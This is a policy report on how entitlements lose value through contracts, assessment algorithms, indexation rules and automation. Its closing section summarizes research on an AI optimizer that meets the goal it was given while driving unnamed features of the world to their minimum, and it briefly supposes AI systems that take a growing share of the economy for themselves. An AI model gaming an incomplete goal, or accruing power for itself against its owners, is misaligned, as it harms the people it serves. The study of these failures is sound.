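Real prison contracts regulate food much as the city in the example does, but more thoroughly. Hart and colleagues looked at the standards of the American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons. There were 463 standards, 38 of them mandatory. The food standards covered the number of meals, the calories, the time between meals and even palatability. Hart and colleagues concluded that a good contract can deal with many aspects of prison life. Such a contract does much less to regulate guards. The mandatory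 standard on force allows guards to use it only as a last resort, for purposes such as self-defense and preventing escapes, which leaves most of the judgment to whoever is on duty. One Tennessee contract required a quarter of the security staff to have a year's experience when the prison opened.

Labor is about two-thirds of the cost of running a prison, so the main way to cut costs is to spend less on guards. In 1995, Tennessee compared one private prison with two public ones over fifteen months and rated all three highly. The private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 in the public ones, and 30 uses of force against 4 and 6. The state attributed some of the gap to differences in reporting. In the same year, a riot broke out at a New Jersey detention center for immigrants run by a company called ESMOR, which had won the contract with a low bid that assumed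 low wages. Some of the guards had previously guarded goods in warehouses, which the contract allowed. But ESMOR broke the contract by giving too little training, and the immigration service did not do all it could to enforce it. When the riot started, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

Two cases prove very little, as Hart and colleagues admitted. DOJ OIG (2016), a report by the US Justice Department's inspector general, compared 14 private prisons under federal contract with similar government-run prisons. For the fiscal years 2011 to 2014, it found more safety and security incidents per prisoner in the private prisons in most key areas. GEO Group, which ran some of them, objected that the inspectors had compared "apples to oranges" and that the data showed its prisons to be at least as safe. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the objection is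 fair to raise, because prisoners were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of prison and a prison that records incidents more carefully will look more dangerous.

*Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* (Mukherjee 2021) uses the timing of prison openings in Mississippi between 1996 and 2004 to account for differences between prisoners in private and public prisons. State law required private prisons to cost at least 10 percent less than public ones, so the state filled private beds first, usually within two weeks of opening. Whether a prisoner went to a private prison therefore depended partly on how many private beds opened during his sentence. Using only that variation, Mukherjee found that prisoners in private prisons served about 90 extra days, or 4.8 percent of the average sentence. The cost of those extra days offset half of the savings from private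 contracting.

The contract paid the company for each occupied bed each day, so it earned more when prisoners were released later. State employees on a parole board decided on release, but they considered conduct reports written by the company's guards. In the raw data, 46 percent of private prisoners had at least one reported violation, compared with 18 percent of public ones. After Mukherjee controlled for differences between the prisoners, those in private prisons were still 9 to 14 percent more likely to have one. Either the private prisons were more disorderly, which would fit with paying guards $35,000 a year instead of $50,000, or their guards reported violations more readily. A contract can hardly specify either. Mukherjee did not find a clear effect on reoffending, but her estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizable one in either direction.

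Brazil offers contrary evidence. In some Brazilian prisons, a private company handles meals, health care, internal security and most other services, while a state-appointed warden supervises the company on site. The company gets a fixed payment regardless of the number of prisoners. *Private Operation with Public Supervision*, by Cabral, Lazzarini and Azevedo, compared 13 public and privately operated prisons in the state of Paraná from 2001 to 2006. The private ones had lower costs and did better on order, security and services to prisoners. *Private Entrepreneurs in Public Services*, by the same researchers, followed prisons that went to private operators and later returned to the state, and found no evidence that quality had deteriorated.

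They explain the result by the warden's career. A company that saves money by neglecting prisoners could bribe the warden with a share of the savings, and a warden who thought only about this month would accept. But he may lose his job over a riot or a scandal, and if he expects to keep it for years, his future salary is worth more than the bribe. This remedy depends on the warden's superiors eventually noticing bad quality. Prisoners can draw attention to it by rioting, but a housebound resident who gets a cold dinner has little power to get anyone fired.

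### Nursing homes after a buyout

Nursing homes fit the model closely. The American government provides about 75 percent of their revenue through Medicare and Medicaid, at a fixed rate per day that does not depend on the quality of care. The patients are frail and often confused, and they tend to go to the nearest home. Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually sell them within three to seven years, so they have strong reasons to raise profits quickly.

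*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,674 nursing homes that private equity firms bought in 128 deals, out of about 12,400 for-profit homes. It followed 4.2 million Medicare patients on short stays, usually to recover after leaving hospital, and counted deaths during the stay and the next 90 days. About one in six patients died in that period.

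A before-and-after comparison with other homes shows an increase in deaths of only 0.3 percentage points, or 2 percent of the average. But patients admitted after the buyouts were less likely to have dementia or to need help with daily activities, which made them cheaper to look after and less likely to die. To correct for this, the researchers compared patients according to whether the for-profit home closest to them was owned by private equity. Distance strongly affects which home people choose, and patients who lived nearer to private equity homes were about as sick as everyone else. With this correction, deaths rose by about 2 percentage points, or 11 percent of the average. Gupta and colleagues calculate that this amounts to about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

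The result applies to patients who choose a home because it is nearby, and the total is based on the assumption that the homes' other patients suffered the same increase. A further analysis found a similar average for Medicare patients generally, although some patients did slightly better under the new owners. The comparison also doesn't show what would happen if private equity firms bought homes that they currently choose not to buy.

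The owners' changes fit the theory. Nursing assistants, who do most of the feeding, washing and moving of patients, worked 3 percent fewer hours per patient per day, while the homes employed more registered nurses, who handle medical treatment. Mortality rose about 14 percent above its usual rate among lower-risk patients and 8 percent among high-risk ones, perhaps because lower-risk patients depend more on somebody having the time to help them to the toilet. The amount billed to Medicare per stay went up by 8 percent, so taxpayers paid more for worse care. Medicare's coverage of nursing home stays did not change.

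Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta (2026), in *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition*, found that the effect of private equity ownership on nursing home staffing depends on local competition. They did not measure deaths. Where patients had many homes to choose from, private equity owners raised total spending on nursing staff by $2.08 per patient per day. Where there were few competitors, they hired more registered nurses but paid for them entirely by cutting other nursing staff. The difference held even among homes that the same firm bought in the same deal, so it is unlikely to come from firms choosing better homes in competitive places. Hart and colleagues had made the related prediction that a contractor has to take account of the harm it does if it loses customers when quality falls.

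Medicare began publishing ratings of one to five stars for each nursing home in December 2008, partly to make choosing a home easier. Homes owned by private equity firms responded more strongly than others and spent about $45,000 more on staff at a typical home. The ratings counted registered nurses twice, once on their own and once in total staffing, and gave no more credit for licensed practical nurses than for cheaper nursing assistants, so these homes increased registered nurses by 17 percent of the average and cut practical nurses by 5 percent. This was probably a gain overall, because registered nurses improve patients' health, but a home that follows the ratings this closely will also spend less on whatever the ratings leave out.

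Earlier studies had mostly found little harm from private equity. Gupta and colleagues point out that many of these studies covered a single state or a few deals, and that an Ohio study with a similar design did not look at deaths. Their findings conflict less with those of Gandhi and colleagues than they seem to, since average mortality can rise even if staffing improves in some competitive areas. But the difference means that the 11 percent rise in mortality is not a fixed effect of private equity ownership.

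### When an assessment sets the amount

Some entitlements promise as much of a service as a person needs. A disabled person might be entitled to help with washing, eating and getting out of bed, with the number of hours set by an assessment. Whoever designs the assessment controls the quantity. Suppose 10,000 people get an average of 40 hours a week at $18 an hour. Revising the scoring so that the average falls to 36 hours saves about $37 million a year without changing the rules on who qualifies.

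Until 2016, a nurse visited each person in Arkansas's Medicaid home-care program and used her own judgment to set their hours of care, up to 56 a week. The state then introduced an algorithm. The nurse asked more than two hundred standard questions, and software used some of the answers to sort people into about two dozen groups, each with a fixed number of hours that the nurse could not change. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with almost everything, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

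Bradley Ledgerwood and other recipients sued with the help of Legal Aid of Arkansas. They described going without food, sitting in soiled clothes and missing treatment because no carer was there. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from using the algorithm on them. In May 2018 a trial judge ruled that the state had adopted the system unlawfully, because the public notice had not properly told people about the rule change. The litigation also exposed mistakes in the software. According to The Verge, a vendor had installed a version that did not account for diabetes problems, and faulty coding of cerebral palsy had affected hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their care hours.

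By this report's test, the Arkansas cut was soft revocation. The state published a rule change, but people could not tell from it who would lose hours or how many. The court ruled on procedure, so the state could still adopt another algorithm if it announced the change correctly. In 2019 Arkansas moved to a different assessment system.

The plaintiffs needed a lawsuit to find the errors. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal cases in which people contested decisions that involved an algorithm, including decisions about government benefits. Among the concluded cases, people who obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved won 101 of 109, and those who obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this doesn't show that evidence caused the wins, because stronger cases probably attract better lawyers, who also get more evidence. A single researcher also classified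 all the cases. But it is hard to see how anyone could have shown that cerebral palsy was miscoded without seeing the code or its results.

Stewart proposes a right to test such a system with altered answers. Dobbs could have entered her own assessment twice, once with cerebral palsy and once without, and compared the hours. If they matched, she would have had evidence for an appeal without the vendor having to disclose its software. Such tests would catch mistakes of this kind, but they would be less useful against a formula that works as designed and gives everybody too little, since every test would come out as expected.

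Australia has been planning a similar change on a much larger scale. Its National Disability Insurance Scheme pays for "reasonable and necessary" support for more than 700,000 people, and planners have traditionally built each person's budget from the particular supports they need. An earlier government dropped a plan for standardized assessments in 2021 after disability groups and state ministers objected. A 2024 law revived the idea of setting a whole budget from a needs assessment. In September 2025 the agency in charge chose a questionnaire called I-CAN, which a trained assessor fills in during an interview. In December 2025, Guardian Australia reported that a computer program would turn the answers into a budget and that staff would have no discretion to change it. The change was due at the time to begin in mid-2026.

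The government justifies the change by saying that people with similar disabilities have been getting very different budgets depending on their planner and how well they could argue. A formula would reduce this unfairness, but it would also let the government lower everyone's budget with a single change. According to the same report, the tribunal that reviews decisions would lose the power to raise a budget and could only send the person back for another assessment. That assessment would produce the same figure if the error was in the formula rather than in the person's answers.

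### Dentists in England

The English National Health Service (NHS) still covers dental care, with fixed charges for most adults and free treatment for children, pregnant women and some people on low incomes. Local health boards must arrange enough of it to meet reasonable needs, but no dentist has to accept a particular patient. In 2022 the BBC contacted nearly 7,000 practices across the United Kingdom. Nine in ten of those offering NHS treatment were not taking new adult patients, and in about a third of council areas the BBC found no practice that was taking them.

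Private practices provide most NHS dental care in England under a contract introduced in 2006, which pays them for a yearly quota of "units of dental activity". For most of that time, a course of treatment earned three units whether it included one filling or six, although six could take several times as long. Practices could avoid this extra work by not taking on people who had gone years without a dentist, or by seeing more private patients and delivering less than their quota. A practice that fell short had to return some of the money, but it had not broken any commitment to the people it turned away.

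The National Audit Office found that 40 percent of adults saw an NHS dentist in the two years to March 2024, compared with 49 percent before the pandemic. Some of the rest did not want to go or preferred to pay privately, but the budget also limits how many people the service can treat. In 2025 a parliamentary committee concluded that the funding and contract would cover about half the population over two years at best. No minister had announced that the other half would lose NHS dentistry, and everyone remained eligible.

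The government changed the payment for courses with several fillings in late 2022. In December 2025 it announced that from April 2026 practices would have to provide some urgent care and would earn more for patients with complex needs. Better payments should make practices more willing to treat the most neglected patients, but people who only want a check-up still have to find a practice that will take them.

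## Guarantees that stay fixed while other people's incomes grow

A guarantee can avoid every loss described so far and still fall behind other people's incomes. Linking a payment to an accurate price index preserves what it can buy, but not its recipients' position relative to people whose incomes grow faster than prices.

In a rich country, incomes usually grow one or two percent a year faster than prices. A government can therefore switch a guarantee from tracking incomes to tracking prices with almost no visible effect at first.

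### The British pension after 1980

Britain's basic state pension is a flat weekly payment to older people who have paid enough national insurance contributions. Between 1975 and 1979, the law required the government to raise it each year by the higher of price inflation and earnings growth, according to a briefing by the charity Age UK (2017). From 1980, under Margaret Thatcher, it had to rise only with prices.

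According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, a single person's pension was worth 23.2 percent of average adult earnings in November 1979 and 17.7 percent in April 1993. The share fell by more than one percentage point between updates only twice. By April 2002 the pension was £75.50 a week, and the government told Parliament that it would have been £102.60 if it had followed earnings since 1979 (Hansard (2002)). The difference was about £1,400 a year. Ritchie's *The UK's Triple Lock pensions* compares the pension with the earnings of full-time employees and finds that it fell from 26 percent in 1979 to a low of 16 percent in 2006, losing about 1.8 percent of its relative value each year.

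Ministers knew about the decline and argued that it was the wrong thing to measure. When a member of Parliament asked for the figures, Gillian Shephard, a junior minister, replied that the key factor was pensioners' total incomes, which had risen by 23 percent in real terms between 1979 and 1986 (Hansard (1990)). This was a reasonable point about the average pensioner, since many also had savings and company pensions, but it did not address people who had little besides the state pension. When Thatcher left office in 1990, 40 percent of pensioners were in poverty after paying for housing, according to The Week's *Unpicking the triple lock*. The usual British measure counts people as poor if their household income is below 60 percent of the median, so a pension that falls behind earnings tends to increase poverty even if it keeps up with prices.

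Parliament voted publicly to link the pension to prices, and anyone who expected wages to grow faster than prices could see that the pension would fall relative to earnings. This decline continued for almost thirty years under that one rule, without Parliament ever having to vote for a pension worth 16 percent of earnings.

In the mid-2000s an independent Pensions Commission recommended restoring the link to earnings. Parliament restored it in the Pensions Act 2007, with effect from 2011.

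### The triple lock

The coalition government that took office in 2010 went further than the new law required. Under its triple lock, the pension rises each April by the highest of price inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5 percent. This makes the pension grow faster than earnings in the long run.

Suppose prices rise 10 percent and earnings 3 percent in one year, and the next year these figures are reversed. After two years, prices and earnings are both 13.3 percent higher. The pension has risen by the higher figure, 10 percent, each year, or 21 percent in total, so it is 6.8 percent higher relative to both. The rule does not reverse that gain later, which is why critics call it a ratchet.

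Between April 2011 and April 2026 the state pension rose 89 percent, compared with 60 percent if it had followed prices and 66 percent if it had followed earnings (Rickman, 2026, *Is the state pension triple lock on borrowed time?*). The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS, 2026) puts the state pension bill at £154 billion a year, £16 billion more than if the pension had been linked to earnings since 2010. By 2050 the extra cost could reasonably be between £5 billion and £40 billion a year. The range is wide because the cost depends on how much prices and earnings fluctuate as well as how fast they grow.

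The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, expects pension spending to rise from 5 percent of national output to about 9 percent by 2075–76, according to LBC's *Pension triple lock to be key driver of public spending pressure*. The office attributes about a third of the increase to the triple lock and much of the rest to the growing number of old people.

Curtice and Clegg (2026) argue in *What a ratchet!* that the pension has now risen far enough. The full new state pension, for people who retired after April 2016, is about 30 percent of median full-time earnings, close to the 31 percent that the Pensions Commission recommended. A typical pensioner household now has about the same income as a typical working-age one. Working-age benefits follow prices, and the state pension has grown twice as fast as unemployment benefit since the triple lock began. The unemployed are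 now falling behind other people's incomes, as pensioners did after 1980.

Defenders of the triple lock can point to how low the pension is. The Week notes that the new state pension, about £12,500 a year, is the lowest in the G7 and less than the £14,400 that a pensions industry body considered the minimum for a single person in 2024. But a low pension is a reason for a planned increase, whereas the triple lock raises the pension most when the economy is unstable.

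The triple lock also gets credit for a fall in pensioner poverty that mostly happened before it was introduced. Curtice and Clegg show that relative poverty among pensioners fell by 15.8 percentage points between 1997–98 and 2011–12, and has risen by 2.3 points since. They attribute much of the fall to a means-tested top-up, now called Pension Credit, which the government raised in line with earnings. The top-up reached the poorest pensioners at far lower cost than a higher pension for everyone, but pensioners have to claim it, and the difficulty of claiming can stop them from getting it.

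Curtice and Clegg would replace the triple lock with a smoothed earnings link. In the two-year example, the pension would rise 10 percent in the first year to protect pensioners from inflation. It would rise only 3 percent in the second year, although earnings rose 10 percent, because that is enough to restore its old ratio to earnings.

On September 29, 2026, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, announced a version of this smoothed link that also keeps the 2.5 percent minimum. It would start in April 2030 and hold the pension at its 2029–30 ratio to earnings, according to Full Fact's *Has the government legislated to ‘adjust’ the state pension triple lock?*. The triple lock is only a policy, but the law requires the pension to rise at least as fast as earnings every year. A smoothed link would break that rule in the catch-up years, so the government needs new legislation, which it has not yet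 introduced. It expects to save £50 billion by 2049–50, while the pensions adviser Hymans Robertson expects about half as much, according to Eastern Eye's *State pension could be £1,600 a year lower by 2050*.

### Twenty years at three rates of growth

If a price-indexed guarantee starts at a share s of average income, and real average income grows at a rate g each year, then after t years

> share = s ÷ (1 + g)^t

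A guarantee of 1,000 a month that starts at 20 percent of average income gives these results after twenty years, in starting prices:

| Real growth per year | Average income | Guarantee's share of it | Years for the share to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7,430 | 13.5% | 35.0 |
| 10% | 33,600 | 3.0% | 7.3 |
| 30% | 950,000 | 0.1% | 2.6 |

The first row is close to what happened in Britain, and China came close to the second in its fastest two decades. The third matches forecasts about full automation, but no large economy has sustained such growth. A sum with no indexation would fall further, to 1.6 percent of average income with 3 percent inflation and 10 percent real growth.

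In all three rows, the holder can buy as much as before, at least by the price index. Whether she has lost anything depends on what she wants to buy and who else wants it.

### Goods that growth doesn't multiply

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch distinguished material goods, which an economy can keep producing more of, from positional goods, whose supply is fixed or whose value depends on other people not having them. Quiet houses near a city center are positional, and so are degrees that help someone stand out to employers. If everyone gets richer, they can all have more shoes, but they can't all have the house by the park. They bid against each other for it, and its price rises with their incomes.

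If people spend a constant share of their income on land, a plot that rents for 300 a month will rent for about 2,000, after adjusting for inflation, following twenty years of 10 percent annual growth. Someone living on 1,000 a month could afford the plot at the start but not twenty years later.

A price index includes rent, so indexation makes up for part of a rise in rents. But the index is based on the average household's spending, so it can be accurate for the whole country and still badly wrong for the people who depend on it. Suppose the average household spends a quarter of its money on rent and a guarantee holder spends half. If rents rise by 50 percent while automation makes everything else 15 percent cheaper, the index rises by only 1.25 percent, and a guarantee of 1,000 goes up to 1,012.50. What the holder used to buy with 1,000 now costs 1,175, so she can afford only 86 percent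 of it.

Land may not become so expensive. Its value depends partly on what people can do with it, and taller buildings and faster trains let more people live near the places they want to be. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate that natural resources, including land, receive less than 5 percent of income and that this share has been fairly flat. That suggests land won't soon take most of the gains from growth. But if the share stays flat, payments for land still grow as fast as income, which is what the rent of 2,000 was based on. How the holder fares therefore depends on whether better buildings and transport let her get by with less land, or land farther away.

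### The cost of taking part

Some goods become necessary because other people have them. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith counted linen shirts as necessities because a respectable day laborer in most of Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without one, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. The smartphone is a modern equivalent. Nobody needed one in 1990, but people now use them to find work, reach their bank and claim benefits.

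Price indexation does not cover new needs, such as a mobile phone. Statisticians add new products to the basket of goods they price, but in a way that keeps the addition from raising the index. A pensioner whose payment has risen with prices since 1990 can buy what she bought then, but has to give something up to get the phone.

In *Poverty in the United Kingdom* (1979), the sociologist Peter Townsend defined people as poor if they lacked the resources to take part in the activities and have the living conditions that were customary in their society. His survey asked about twelve signs of deprivation, such as having no refrigerator, no week's holiday away from home, or no party on a child's last birthday. He thought he had found an income level below which deprivation increased sharply. In 1981 the economist David Piachaud objected that some items measured taste. One of them was not having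 a cooked breakfast most days, and many well-off people preferred cereal.

In *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983), Amartya Sen argued that poverty should be judged by an absolute standard of what people are able to do, such as appear in public without shame, but that the money and goods they need to meet it depend on the society they live in. For example, people can get to work and to the shops without a car in a village where nobody has one, but not in a suburb built for drivers.

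Sen's account explains why a price-indexed guarantee can leave its holders worse off in absolute terms. It does not imply that the guarantee should follow average income, because the cost of taking part in society may rise more slowly. Average income in the 30 percent row rises 190-fold, and it is hard to imagine that appearing in public without shame would cost 190 times as much. A government that accepted Sen's argument would have to keep measuring the cost of ordinary participation, and whoever decided what participation requires would control the size of the guarantee.

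### Influence as a share of spending

Holders may also need money to defend the guarantee. Economists often model lobbying with a formula that Gordon Tullock made popular in 1980:

> influence = own side's spending ÷ everyone's spending

Suppose that 90 percent of people live on a guarantee worth 20 percent of average income, and the other 10 percent receive the rest. The guarantee holders then have 18 percent of all income. If both groups spend 1 percent of their income on politics, and influence is proportional to spending, the holders have 18 percent of the influence. If the guarantee rises only with prices while average income grows 10 percent a year in real terms, after twenty years the holders have 2.7 percent of income and of influence. To get back to 18 percent of influence, they would have to spend 8 percent of their income on politics while the others still spent 1 percent. With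 30 percent annual growth, they would have to spend more than twice their entire income.

This formula exaggerates the effect of money if each additional dollar persuades fewer people than the one before. A common variant uses the square root of each side's spending. The holders then start with 32 percent of the influence and end with 14 percent in the 10 percent case, which is a large loss but far from a collapse. The formula also treats each group as one actor. A few rich people can agree on a campaign more easily than millions of people with 1,000 a month, who each have reason to let the others pay. But rich people often disagree, and much of their spending cancels out.

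The formula's most important omission is votes. British pensioners lost ground against workers for almost thirty years and then won the triple lock, which later governments hesitated to touch because so many voters are old. Pierson's account of why governments avoid cutting pensions also relies on pensioners being numerous and organized, and they remain so as their relative income falls. The formula is therefore a better guide to decisions that voters seldom notice, such as the wording of an indexation rule, and to countries where votes count for little.

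### Having enough

In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, not whether some have more than others. He imagined ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive, when there are only forty units. If they share equally, each gets four and all ten die, but if eight people get five units each, those eight can live. Frankfurt also thought that comparing ourselves with others distracts us from working out what we actually want and how much money that takes.

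Fast growth makes his argument stronger. Suppose a guarantee starts at 1,000 a month, or 20 percent of average income, and the allocator lets it fall to 5 percent over twenty years. If average income grows 10 percent a year, the holder ends up with about 1,680 a month in starting prices, 68 percent more than at first. With 30 percent growth, even a guarantee that fell to 1 percent of average income would pay about 9,500. Someone who insisted on keeping 20 percent would have to explain why a ninefold increase is not enough.

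For this reason, the word "revocation" fits relative decline less well than it fits rising prices or longer queues, and a legislature could reasonably promise people a decent living and no more. But the 1,680 and the 9,500 come from guarantees that grew. A price-indexed guarantee stays at 1,000 in real terms however fast incomes grow, so its holders get none of the gains. The argument that a decent living is enough supports such a guarantee only if 1,000 was enough at the start and still is after changes in rents and the cost of taking part in society.

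Frankfurt accepted that inequality can have harmful effects. In *On Inequality* (2015), he wrote that very rich people may gain improper influence over elections and regulation, and he wanted laws and courts to deal with that directly. This works as long as people without much money can get such laws passed. If they can't, people who have enough today can't be sure of having enough later.

### Evidence on wellbeing

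Economists have studied whether falling behind makes people unhappy. In 1974 Richard Easterlin found that richer people in a country tend to be happier than poorer ones, but that Americans on average had not become happier as the country grew richer. Both findings could be explained if people compare their incomes with those of others, because growth does not change the average person's rank. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the second finding in 2008. They used data from many more countries and found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, and that satisfaction generally rose with economic growth. This suggests that absolute income matters a good deal, though the United States remained an exception.

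Studies of individuals also show that relative income matters. Erzo Luttmer (2005) matched an American survey to earnings in each respondent's area. Among people with the same income, those living among higher earners tended to be less happy, by about as much as if their own income had fallen by a similar amount. The association was stronger for people who socialized more with their neighbors. However, people choose where to live, so those in expensive areas may differ in other ways.

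David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez avoided that problem in an experiment published in 2012. They told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed everyone's pay. Among employees who earned less than the median for their department and occupation, those told about the website became less satisfied with their pay and their jobs. People above the median became no happier. Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2020) studied Norway, where everyone's tax records became easy to search online in 2001. The gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians grew by about 29 percent, though the change affected only what people knew about each other's incomes.

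These results are good evidence that people suffer from knowing that they have less than others around them, but weaker evidence that people living on a price-indexed guarantee would suffer in the same way. The studies compared people with neighbors, colleagues and fellow citizens who mostly earned somewhat more, not thirty or a thousand times as much. If 90 percent of people lived on the same guarantee, most of a recipient's neighbors would be in her position, and she might compare herself with them and ignore the rich. Or she might see the rich online every day and compare herself with them instead.

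### After full automation

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka survey policies for an economy in which AI can do every essential task. They describe output as depending on both physical capital, which includes robots and computing hardware, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. As long as some of the thinking requires people, their work is scarce and earns a large share of income. Once AI can do all of it, human work no longer limits output. AI software is easy to copy, so it becomes abundant and its share of income shrinks too. Hardware is then the scarce input, and in the long run nearly all income goes to its owners.

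Income would then be as unequal as the ownership of capital, unless governments redistributed it. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite a coefficient of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and more than 0.9 for the ownership of public stocks.

One remedy they consider is a universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone. They point out that a fixed nominal payment would quickly become irrelevant in a growing economy, so the government would have to index it to total output or to capital. This is simple arithmetic, but their model shows why the choice of index matters, because a payment linked to wages, as in Britain, would not keep up with average income. If wages grow by 2 percent a year and average income grows by 10 percent, such a payment falls from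 20 percent of average income to 4.4 percent in twenty years, even though the government follows the indexation rule exactly.

Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to oppose indexation and to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than capital income and output. They present this as speculation, but the owners would have much to gain. A basic income worth 20 percent of average income, paid to everyone, costs 20 percent of all income. If nearly all income comes from capital, a capital tax of about 20 percent pays for it. If the basic income rises only with prices while the economy grows 10 percent a year in real terms, a tax of 3 percent is enough after twenty years. The owners would gain 17 percent of the economy without any cut to the payment. They would also have most of the money available for lobbying, and an indexation clause is the sort of technical matter on which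 lobbying money has the most effect.

Growiec and colleagues prefer to give everyone a share of capital, which would grow with the economy without an index. A historical comparison suggests that ownership might not preserve influence. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of Europe's productive capital and controlled its governments. They lost most of their power over the next century or two, in some countries without violence, even though new industry needed a great deal of capital and they seemed well placed to dominate it.

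Landlords lost ground during industrialization because land stopped being the most important form of capital and much of the growth came from new firms in which they had no stake. A modern fund that buys every listed company has the same weakness, because it misses firms that are still private. Industrialists also understood their factories better than landlords did and kept much of the profit. Such losses compound. If newcomers take 1 percent of the total in each round of growth, diluting all existing owners proportionally, the original owners' share halves in 69 rounds. If newcomers take 10 percent, it halves in fewer than seven. Faster growth makes each round shorter. In an automated economy, the newcomers could be AI systems that earn and invest on their own account.

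Families that kept their estates are easier to notice than those that lost them to revolution, land reform or bad investments, so the many aristocratic descendants who are still rich may make the aristocrats' losses look smaller than they were. A family can also lose relative power and still live far better than before. A moderately well-off descendant of a duke has antibiotics and air travel, which the duke did not. This is Frankfurt's argument again, and it depends on other people continuing to respect the descendant's property.

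The strongest reply is that AI systems, unlike industrialists, might not have aims of their own. If the AI systems managing new firms work faithfully for the owners, people who own a given share of the capital also control that share of the managers, and no rival class appears. This depends on whether developers can build AI systems that stay faithful while running firms their owners barely understand.

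Growiec and colleagues describe one scenario in which AI systems keep their own earnings and build their own robots and computers while respecting human property. The human economy continues, but its share of the total shrinks toward zero. A basic income indexed to humans' capital income would rise every year as promised and still become a vanishing fraction of the whole economy.

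## Whether a written specification can stop an optimizing allocator

A better index would keep a basic income from falling behind, and better rules would have prevented many of the other losses described so far. A drafter who knew of all these failures might hope to write a specification (the terms that define what counts as honoring the entitlement) that prevents any loss of value. Whether that can work depends on the allocator's goal.

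### The cheapest way to comply

Suppose a service has L features that its holders care about, such as the freshness of the food, the hour it arrives and the patience of the driver. Let q₁ to q_L be the levels of these features, with higher levels better for the holder. The specification sets a floor f for J of the features and doesn't mention the rest. Each feature also has a lowest feasible level b, which the allocator couldn't go below even if it wanted to. Nobody can wash a person in zero minutes, for example. An allocator that wants to spend as little as possible solves

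> minimize C(q), subject to q_j ≥ f_j for the J features in the specification and q_i ≥ b_i for all L

where the cost C rises with the level of every feature.

In the allocator's cheapest plan, every costly feature that the specification leaves out is at its lowest feasible level. If one of these features, say the driver's patience, were above that level, the allocator could lower it slightly, still meet every floor, and spend less. By the same reasoning, every feature in the specification is exactly at its floor.

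This can happen even if the allocator doesn't dislike the holders or know which features they value. But it must be able to lower one feature without affecting the others. If food can arrive hot only when a nearby kitchen has just cooked it, a minimum temperature also protects freshness.

When an agency has a savings target, adding a clause to the specification shifts its cuts to whatever remains unspecified. A contractor that keeps all its savings has already cut everything it can, so a new floor raises one feature and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose an agency must save $12 on each home visit and can cut six features. Further savings on a feature get harder as the cuts to it deepen, so the agency spreads the cuts evenly. Deeper cuts also hurt the client more, so that saving s dollars on one feature costs the client s² ÷ 4 dollars.

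| Features still open to cuts | Saving on each | Client's total loss per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| 5 | $2.40 | $7.20 |
| 3 | $4.00 | $12.00 |
| 2 | $6.00 | $18.00 |

Clauses that protect three of the six features double the client's loss, because the agency still needs its $12 and takes it all from the other three. This example treats all the features as equally important, and a clause does better if it protects a feature whose loss would hurt far more than the others. With enough clauses, the agency may also be unable to reach its target, and then it has to ask for money or for an open cut.

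### A robot with an incomplete goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved similar results about a robot that works for a person. The world has L attributes, and the person is better off with more of any of them, but limited resources rule out some combinations. The person can name only J of the attributes, fewer than L, and gives the robot a score that depends on those alone. The robot then changes the world step by step until it reaches the highest possible score, or keeps raising the score forever if there is no maximum.

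Their example is software that ranks posts on a social network. Its designers want to maximize the sum of four things: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Space and attention are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The designers find the first two easiest to measure, so they tell the software to maximize those.

Starting values of 3, 3, 6 and 6 add up to 18. As the software raises the first two, the total climbs to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls. If the lowest feasible level is zero, the software ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1. The designers are better off at first, but end up worse off than if they had never switched the software on. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulations, the same thing eventually happened whichever two attributes the designers named.

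Their first theorem says that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the person didn't name is at its minimum in that state. The proof is nearly the same as the argument about the cheapest plan. If an unnamed attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a named one, and get a higher score. They point out that the person may still be better off, because she may gain more from the named attributes than she loses on the others.

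The second theorem gives the conditions under which the person must end up below a given level of well-being, however low. The first condition is that the set of possible states of the world at least that good is compact, which here means roughly that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or unacceptable. The second is that at least one unnamed attribute can fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the robot eventually pushes the person below that level, whatever score she gave it. If the first condition fails, there is some score and some path for the robot that avoids this.

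Even in the acceptable state with the highest score, the robot can raise its score by lowering an unnamed attribute and raising a named one. No acceptable state has a score that high, so a robot that keeps improving its score must leave the acceptable states.

The compactness condition holds, for example, when the gain from more of an attribute shrinks toward zero relative to the resources it uses, under some technical assumptions. It fails if the attributes are perfect substitutes. If an extra dollar spent on someone's food always made up for a dollar less spent on her care, moving money from care to food would never hurt her.

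Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. The first is to require the robot to keep every attribute its instructions don't name at its starting level, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. But the robot has to know what all the attributes are, and they concede that this is hard when the list is long and unknown. The equivalent for an entitlement would be a clause saying that nothing about the service may get worse. Enforcing it would require a record of what the service used to be like, including details such as how patient the drivers were.

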